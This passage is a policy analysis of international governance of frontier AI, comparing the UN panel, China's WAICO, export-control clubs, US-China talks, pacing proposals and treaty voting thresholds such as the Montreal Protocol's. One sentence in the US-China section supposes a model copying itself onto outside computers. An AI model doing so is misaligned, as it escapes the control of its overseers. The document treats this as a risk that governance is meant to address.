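Two days later, ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) announced that the Dialogue had given "every country a voice in shaping the future of AI". That description is generous, because five-minute speeches from all 193 UN members would have taken about 16 hours, or two full working days, leaving no time for the panel, the companies or discussion.

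ITU said the Dialogue focused on scientific collaboration as the basis for addressing trust, equity and access, and reported no new commitments from governments or developers. The lack of commitments was not a failure, since the Assembly had asked the Dialogue's co-chairs only for a summary. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

### The case for giving every country a seat

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a technology that will shape everyone's future cannot be left to a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

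In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) point out that data and models cross borders easily, so one country's regulations can't easily contain the risks, and no country can escape them. They want a global framework centred on the UN. If a model makes it easier to start an epidemic, people in Ghana or Peru could die from it without their governments having had a say in how the developer tested the model.

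Most governments have also been absent from earlier efforts. In 2023 Guterres set up an advisory body of 39 experts, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The experts compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them. 118 countries, well over half of the UN's membership, had joined none. The experts recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the new panel came directly from that advice.

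When the Assembly created the two bodies, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for the "full inclusion" of developing countries in shaping AI governance, the UN reported. China's government and state press make the same case. In November 2026, a commentary in the Economic Daily said that developing countries were seriously under-represented and that the technology was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

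Supporters also warn that countries may ignore or resist rules that others wrote for them. Some evidence comes from the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Brazil and India refused to join for years, partly, they said, because they had not helped draft it. Brazil joined anyway in 2022, so its resistance was not permanent. Countries may also reject the result of a vote they took part in, as Brazil and South Africa did with OOXML.

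For frontier AI, wide participation matters most after a model leaves the developer's control. Anyone can download the best Chinese open models, so criminals can misuse them in any country, and local police have to respond. Developers could also move training to a place with no rules, and a universal agreement would leave fewer such places. These points don't explain why the United States or China would accept limits on their own companies, which is the first question for governments that prefer smaller groups.

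The supporters also want different things from the UN. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The European Union emphasised scientific independence. For many developing countries, the pressing problem is too little access to AI rather than too much capability in a few companies, which is a fair priority for a country without enough computers or trained staff. So not all of the 117 countries that voted for the panel were voting to restrain frontier developers.

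### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. WAICO aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

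The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By November there were 38 founding members. The United States is not one of them, so China is the only leading AI state in the organisation.

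WAICO's voting rule is much like that of the UN's cybercrime committee. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO's Council, where every member has a seat, decides by consensus. If members have exhausted every effort to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide instead. At least two-thirds of all members must attend.

With 38 members, 26 would have to be present. If only 26 came and all voted, 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes and 13 members could block it. China has no formal veto under these numbers, but it will rarely need one because it is the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members.

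The voting rule may not matter much for safety because WAICO does not seem designed to restrict developers. After the signing, Chinese state television described it as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said joining would not impose "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The organisation's first priority is capacity-building. It will also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source AI and support the UN's role. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

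China Economic Review portrayed WAICO as a bid to shape technology governance outside the UN. The Chinese government presents it as support for the UN, and Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions could prove right. The organisation is legally separate from the UN, but 38 countries that meet regularly in Shanghai could also coordinate their votes at the UN. Alone, they would fall well short of the 65 votes needed to block an important question in the General Assembly.

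WAICO is not yet operating. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep pushing to get the organisation running. The Council can admit non-members as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, so the United States could in principle attend without joining.

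### What a panel can add without making rules

Guterres expects the UN panel to let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing" whatever their technical capacity, Newsday reported. This could also help countries in other forums. Many national bodies abstained on the Simon and Speck ciphers, probably because they lacked cryptographers. If the panel's annual summary is reliable, a government with three AI specialists could use it to decide how to vote on a standard or what to ask of a company selling models in its market.

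The panel could also work towards an agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, which ISO and IEC lack. It may not set a limit on that help itself. But if 40 experts from many countries concluded that a particular test measured the danger well, a legislature would find it easier to write that test into law.

The usual model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its authors also review published research and avoid prescribing policy. The main difference is that government delegates must approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while the scientists make sure that it still matches the full report.

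Approving the summaries gives governments a stake in the findings, but it also lets them remove material. In 2014 delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income from the summary of a climate report, because some governments feared how others would use them in treaty negotiations. The material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read. Approval also doesn't commit governments to much. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" that report at a climate conference.

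The UN's AI panel has no such approval stage. Its co-chairs hear governments' views up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no power to edit the report. That should make the report possibly blunter and also quicker to produce, which suits a subject that changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC's main assessments have come five to eight years apart. The drawback is that a government can dismiss the AI panel's findings more easily, and the United States objected to the panel before it had written anything.

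Line-by-line approval would probably be a mistake here. The United States or China could use it to remove an awkward sentence about its own companies, and it would make the annual schedule hard to keep.

Access to evidence is a bigger problem than approval. Climate scientists in many countries can measure temperatures and compare their results, but the most important evidence about frontier AI often comes from developers' unreleased models and unpublished tests. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the UN panel has no right to receive developers' reports on their models, so it depends on what companies choose to disclose about the newest systems.

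## Clubs of capable states

When the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, it already belonged to several smaller groups that work on AI. These clubs admit only chosen states, usually those with the relevant capability or shared policies. A club can leave out the countries most likely to object, and its members may already hold the evidence that the UN panel has to ask for. Clubs still need a way to make decisions, and one of the oldest technology clubs gives every member a veto.

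### Wassenaar and the hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996, replacing a Cold War committee through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license, and other members cannot veto those exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Any member can, however, block a change to the lists.

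In December 2013 the members added hacking tools to their control list. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, human rights groups in France and Britain had demanded controls after the Arab Spring uprisings, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. The new entries concerned "intrusion software", roughly meaning code that gets past a device's protections and then extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The members listed the systems that create, deliver and command this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

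The definition also covered a lot of ordinary security work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser usually writes a short program to prove the flaw is real, then sends it with an explanation to the browser's maker, often in another country. That program fitted the definition as well as spyware did, so the explanation could need an export licence.

Every member except the United States put the control into its national rules, according to a participant in the later negotiations writing in The Hill. The US Commerce Department published its own draft in 2015. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) describes a vocal protest against it, particularly from the security industry. The US government then decided not to implement the control and promised to seek its complete deletion, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*.

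Deletion also needed consensus, which the United States did not get. In December 2017 the members instead exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology control. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed similar relief for people who dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The United States brought its own rules into line in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

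So a club of technically advanced governments agreed on a specific rule but misjudged the industry it affected. Keeping the membership small did not bring security researchers into the negotiations, and the need for consensus then slowed the correction. An AI club could easily make a similar mistake. For example, a ban on sharing methods that make models behave dangerously would also stop outside testers from reporting those methods to developers.

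### Working around Russia's veto

Russia is a founding member of Wassenaar. In recent years it has vetoed several additions to the control lists, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments. It also obstructs new members such as Montenegro, which had met every condition for joining, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

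Other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced a framework for controls agreed among smaller groups of countries. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this approach "Wassenaar minus one". A growing number of states and the European Union have since controlled items that Wassenaar members discussed but could not list. CSIS sees this as an early step towards a new regime and warns that the members would first have to align their strategies.

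Russia has the same formal veto here as in the talks on autonomous weapons, but it can block less because Wassenaar's lists have legal force only through national law. Governments that want a control can adopt it themselves without Russia's agreement. Without a common list, though, exporters may find gaps between one country's rules and another's. SIPRI found that Wassenaar still makes small updates to its lists, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Wassenaar's members revised their guidance for exporters in December 2025.

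Export controls that matter more to AI did not depend on Wassenaar. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, adopted their own restrictions in 2023. Three governments were enough because few companies can make this equipment.

### Promises by the G7 and by companies

The G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models for risks, protect them from theft, share information about incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. Reaching agreement took the G7 five months, compared with the four years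 ISO and IEC spent on their management standard for AI.

The G7 code does not set a level of risk at which a developer should stop. China and Russia are outside the process, although about 50 governments have joined a "Friends Group" that supports it. Since 2025 the OECD has published reports in which companies describe how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round. The reports make companies easier to compare, but each company writes its own answers and nobody audits them.

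The company commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were firmer. Sixteen developers signed at first, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and publish both before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. That is much closer to a meaningful rule than anything ISO or IEC has published on AI.

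The signatories included most of the leading American developers and a few Chinese ones, such as Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. By the end of 2025, twelve of the 20, none of them Chinese, had published a framework of this kind. Governments had not given themselves the power to penalise the other eight. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. Under the EU's later code for general-purpose models, companies can make a similar promise as a way of meeting a legal duty, and a regulator reads their reports.

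### Institutes that test models together

At the same summit, ten governments and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has not joined.

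The members have run several joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts examined one of Meta's Llama models, partly to find out how much small differences in method change the results. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards designed mainly for English also worked in other languages. A third test, in 2025, covered the risk that AI agents might leak private information, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks.

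This work addresses the lack of a measure, which kept ISO and IEC from setting limits. If ten institutes run the same test and get the same answer, legislators can use it with more confidence. But the early exercises used models that anyone could download, which governments can easily share. An institute that joins the network does not gain the right to examine unreleased models, and still needs agreements with individual developers to do so.

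The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name probably reflects American politics, but it also fairly describes what the network does. Its members compare and improve evaluation methods, but they don't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

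### Why fewer parties might agree on more

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier AI suits a small group of states because so few companies can build it. International rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. The supply chain is narrower still, with only one to three companies involved in many steps of making AI chips. By comparison, each nuclear item under international export controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

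Cost limits the number of capable states. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and another increase of that size was possible by 2030. The data centre for it would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and would be hard for governments to overlook. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such concentrations of chips unnecessary.

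Small groups are also less likely to block a draft under strict consensus. If each member independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that a group of n members blocks the draft is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

| Members | Example | Chance of a block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | United States and China | 2% |
| 10 | Network of AI institutes | 10% |
| 42 | Wassenaar Arrangement | 34% |
| 193 | United Nations | 86% |

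The United States and China are far more likely than most countries to object to limits on their own companies, so the assumed 2% chance of objecting is much too low for them. In Wassenaar, a single hostile member has mattered more than the other 41. Choosing members who want the rule therefore helps more than having fewer members, but the states that matter most for frontier AI may not want it.

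Belfield proposes making membership valuable. Countries would first regulate their own developers, and an international agency would then check those national regulatory systems. Under a further agreement, a country without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips. This would create the outside pressure that externality standards need, because a government that refused to join would lose access to chips its companies want.

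The incentive weakens as China learns to do without American chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right on both counts, the threat of cutting off chips will work for a while, but each use of it gives China another reason to stop relying on them.

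### Who is left out

The usual objection to clubs, and the main argument for universal participation, is that a few governments write the rules while people everywhere bear the risks of AI. Supporters of clubs can reply that outsiders lose nothing when members restrain their own companies. If American and British developers test their models more carefully, people in Ghana and Peru are safer too, even though neither country had a vote.

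That reply works for the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, but not for a club that restricts other countries. Belfield's chip agreement would let members decide which countries could build advanced AI, and an excluded government could fairly suspect the members of protecting their own industries. Members could partly address this suspicion by publishing their conditions and admitting any country that met them.

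China's absence is more of a practical problem. A club of the United States and its allies could slow its companies while Chinese developers caught up, and fear of this would make members reluctant to agree on demanding rules. Supporters can answer that the strongest models are American, so better safeguards on them would reduce the largest risks now, and China could join later. In Belfield's plan for an American-led project to build frontier AI, agreements with adversaries come in the last of five phases.

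China may not wait for the fifth phase. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Under such a deal, the club's members would have to give up part of the advantage that attracted them to it.

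### The United States and China as a club of two

The United States and China would be the smallest club that could cover nearly all frontier AI development. They had little official contact on AI in 2025. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that October, Xi listed AI among promising fields for cooperation, but the meeting was mostly about trade.

The United States and China made more progress in September 2026. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, officials discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the end of the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"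 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

This gap could matter in an emergency. A government that discovers a model copying itself onto outside computers may hesitate to tell its main rival, and without an agreed trigger it can persuade itself that the incident is not serious enough to report. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two governments to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to discuss slowing the pace of development.

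Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is easier than accepting limits, and it could eventually give both governments the same evidence about what is dangerous. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

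The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement, but reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

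The two versions are compatible, and an omission from one does not prove that Bessent overstated the result. But it is hard to hold a country to an agreement that only the other side has described. "Major" is also undefined, and neither country has offered to let the other verify anything. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the presidents' understanding had not changed the US position there.

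Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A meeting is easier to arrange with only two parties, but there is no third country to mediate when a dispute over trade or Taiwan affects the talks on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

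### Amodei's plan for pacing

Several people proposed new limits in late 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a three-step plan that autumn. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of development together. Finally, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

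*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the first two steps into an outline for American legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host the embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on AI systems that help build their successors, so that people have time to study each new model before it speeds up work on the next. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

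A waiting period is specific, and an evaluator inside the company could check it, so this is one of the few proposals that could pass all four tests for a meaningful rule. But it would apply only to developers under American law. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the chip controls that maintain the American lead. If Salib is right about China, that condition makes the third step much harder. The domestic steps have problems too, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

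### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a club of developers instead. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on a series of limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

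The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of five, so a lower number means better prediction. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power and gives a single figure. Engineers had a roughly similar measure when they limited the temperature of appliance handles.

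Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers now improve models a great deal through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. This training can make a model better at writing malware without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would be simple to check, but it would push companies towards that kind of training and might not restrict the abilities that people worry about.

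### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had presented the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), gives its four aims:

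- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could become meaningful rules if governments decided what developers must report, how quickly, and which experts they must admit. The other two are too broad to check. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and these may be more precise. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

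The G20 is an unusual club because it includes the two leading AI states, the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union. That answers much of the objection about China and some of the objection about legitimacy. But it brings back the problem of consensus, because the G20 decides that way and Russia is a member here too. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, concludes that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The G20 can proceed without a major member, as it did in Johannesburg in 2025, when the other leaders adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. But a compact on frontier AI adopted without the United States would leave out most of the developers it was meant for.

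### What a host state can do alone

Washington's public approach to US AI developers is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

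The US government had been much more forceful in June. On the 12th, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An executive order that month had described early government access to new models as voluntary and denied creating any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing requirement in practice.

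No international body in these cases has made a frontier developer withdraw a model. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two, using a legal power it already had, without a treaty or a vote, and anyone could see whether Anthropic had complied. It could not have done the same to DeepSeek. Its criteria also remain hidden, since the administration was still refusing in November to release information about how its testing framework works. Customers in other countries also lost the two models, and their governments had no say in the withdrawal or the decision to end it.

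## Voting rules that give capable countries extra weight

The United States did not need a vote to restrain Anthropic, and other countries could not have forced it to do so by voting. Some treaties account for this unequal power. Unlike the European standards bodies, which give more populous countries more votes, these treaties give each member one vote, but they take effect or change only when states with enough of the relevant industry agree. Another way to give the most capable states more influence is to reserve seats for them on the decision-making board.

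### The Montreal Protocol's thresholds

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, the treaty needed at least eleven ratifications before it could take effect, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. It met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed.

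The consumption condition mattered more than the number of states because it assured each large consumer that it would not be cutting back while most of its competitors carried on. The United States was the largest consumer, with somewhat less than a third of the total, so it could not have stopped the treaty alone.

A second threshold applies to tightening the limits. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the original text, which requires members to try to reach consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of the members voting can adopt a tighter limit, provided they represent at least half of all members' consumption. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members are notified. States usually have to consent to each new obligation, but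 members of the protocol consented in advance by joining.

This power covers only chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* gives an example of each. Tighter limits agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 bound all parties, while an amendment agreed in London in 1990 changed the rules only for states that had ratified it.

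The protocol also made some cuts automatic. Members had to reduce their consumption of the main CFCs to 80% of the 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The second cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the members voting, who together accounted for two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that opposed this cut needed that majority to stop it, whereas Russia could hold up a rule on autonomous weapons by objecting alone.

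In 1990 the members dropped the requirement that the countries voting for a limit account for half of consumption. The new rule, which UNEP reproduces, keeps the overall two-thirds majority and adds separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other countries voting. Rich countries used most of the chemicals in the 1980s, so a few of them could have blocked any new limit under the old rule. Now neither group can impose a limit on the other. In practice the members have adopted tighter limits by consensus, but a government that refuses to compromise knows the others could vote instead.

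### Trade bans and money for substitutes

The protocol penalized non-members by restricting their trade in the controlled chemicals. Members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could not export them to non-members either. Other members could, but those exports counted as the exporting country's own consumption and used up part of its allowance. A non-member could escape the import ban by showing that it complied with the treaty anyway.

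Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out at first. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for the alternatives. In London in 1990, members agreed to set up a fund for this. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member has since ratified the protocol.

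World consumption of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%, which probably makes this the most successful environmental treaty. The voting rules explain only part of this success. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had publicly backed international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

### Tonnage conditions in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives each member state one vote. Many of its treaties, however, take effect only after states with a set share of the world's merchant tonnage have joined them.

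Such rules can cause long delays. In 2004 IMO members adopted a treaty on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread invasive species. To take effect, the treaty had to be ratified by 30 states with 35% of world shipping tonnage. By January 2016, 47 states had ratified it, but their fleets came to at most 34.56%, according to PortNews' *Criteria for entry into force of BWM Convention not yet reached* (2016), and officials were still checking the figures. Finland's ratification that September brought the total to 35.14% (IMO, 2016), and the treaty took effect a year later.

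A ship's tonnage counts toward the country where it is registered, which is often not the owner's own. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, lists Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands as the three largest registries, with about 45% of the world's carrying capacity between them. The largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. Weighting by tonnage therefore gives much of the extra weight to states that sell registration rather than to those whose companies run the ships.

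For amendments, the IMO's older treaties required two-thirds of members to formally accept each change. IMO's *Conventions* notes that none of the amendments to its 1960 safety treaty between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances. Under newer treaties, an amendment takes effect unless a third of the members, or members with half the world's tonnage, object in time.

### How the United States delayed the net-zero framework

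In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a "net-zero framework" for large ships by 63 votes to 16. Ships would gradually have to lower the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuel, and those that missed their targets would have to make up the difference, for example by paying into a fund. Formal adoption was due in October.

Adoption required two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant section of the IMO's pollution treaty. The IMO counts 108 such parties, so 37 could block the framework if all 108 voted. The United States had one of those votes and very little tonnage, since North American companies own 4% of the world fleet's carrying capacity.

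The United States instead used threats from outside the treaty. A week before the vote, three cabinet secretaries said the government was considering visa restrictions and other measures against supporters of the framework (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN's Global Carbon Tax Proposal*). gCaptain (2025) also mentions port levies and tariffs. Lloyd's List reported that during the meeting, the US delegation tried to bring back the requirement for formal acceptance by two-thirds of governments, which had defeated the amendments of the 1960s.

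On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the committee agreed by 57 votes to 49. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) notes that some of the 57 had supported the framework in April. Postponement needed only a simple majority. If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption and only those 49 had said yes, the framework would have received 46% of the vote, short of the two-thirds it needed.

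The framework's supporters also worried about tonnage. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) explains that states that together held more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned a successful vote by objecting in writing. The opponents already included Liberia, which has the largest registry. American pressure was probably decisive for some governments, but Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping industries, had their own doubts.

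The framework seemed to recover in 2026. In May, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the talks were "back on track", according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The framework was still largely intact in early September, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But a later working group ended without an agreed text, and some delegations argued that the pollution treaty did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December for the postponed vote. On 30 November it gave that day to the regular committee instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

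In the end, the committee agreed on the outline of a weaker text. The original had two levels of emissions targets. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new outline starts with one level and splits it into two later, without giving the date or the numbers. Companies that miss their targets could also invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that negotiations resume in April 2027 and that the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Dominguez argued that forcing a vote would have made later work on implementation harder.

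Most members, including China, the European Union and Brazil, still supported the original framework. The IMO's rules gave the United States no special power to stop them, but a state with a large enough economy can penalize other countries for how they vote.

### Reserved seats at the atomic energy agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board gives seats on the next board to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium, and to the most advanced country from any region the ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 seats, and all the agency's members elect the other 22.

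Each governor on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has one vote and no veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China, which hold designated seats, voted against the finding but could not block it. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency a few weeks later, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

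An AI board modeled on the IAEA's would guarantee seats for the United States and China, which would bring expertise that most members lack, without letting either block a decision. The arrangement is hard to change, though. In 1999 IAEA members approved expanding the board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections voluntarily and only at sites they choose, while the treaty's other members must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. As members of the IAEA's board, the most advanced countries therefore help to enforce rules that mainly bind other countries. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to inspect the most advanced countries first, so they would have much less reason to support it.

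### A two-thirds condition for computing capacity

If an AI treaty copied the Montreal Protocol and took effect when states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity had joined, any state with more than a third could block it alone, because the others could not reach two-thirds without it. A state with two-thirds or more could meet the condition by itself.

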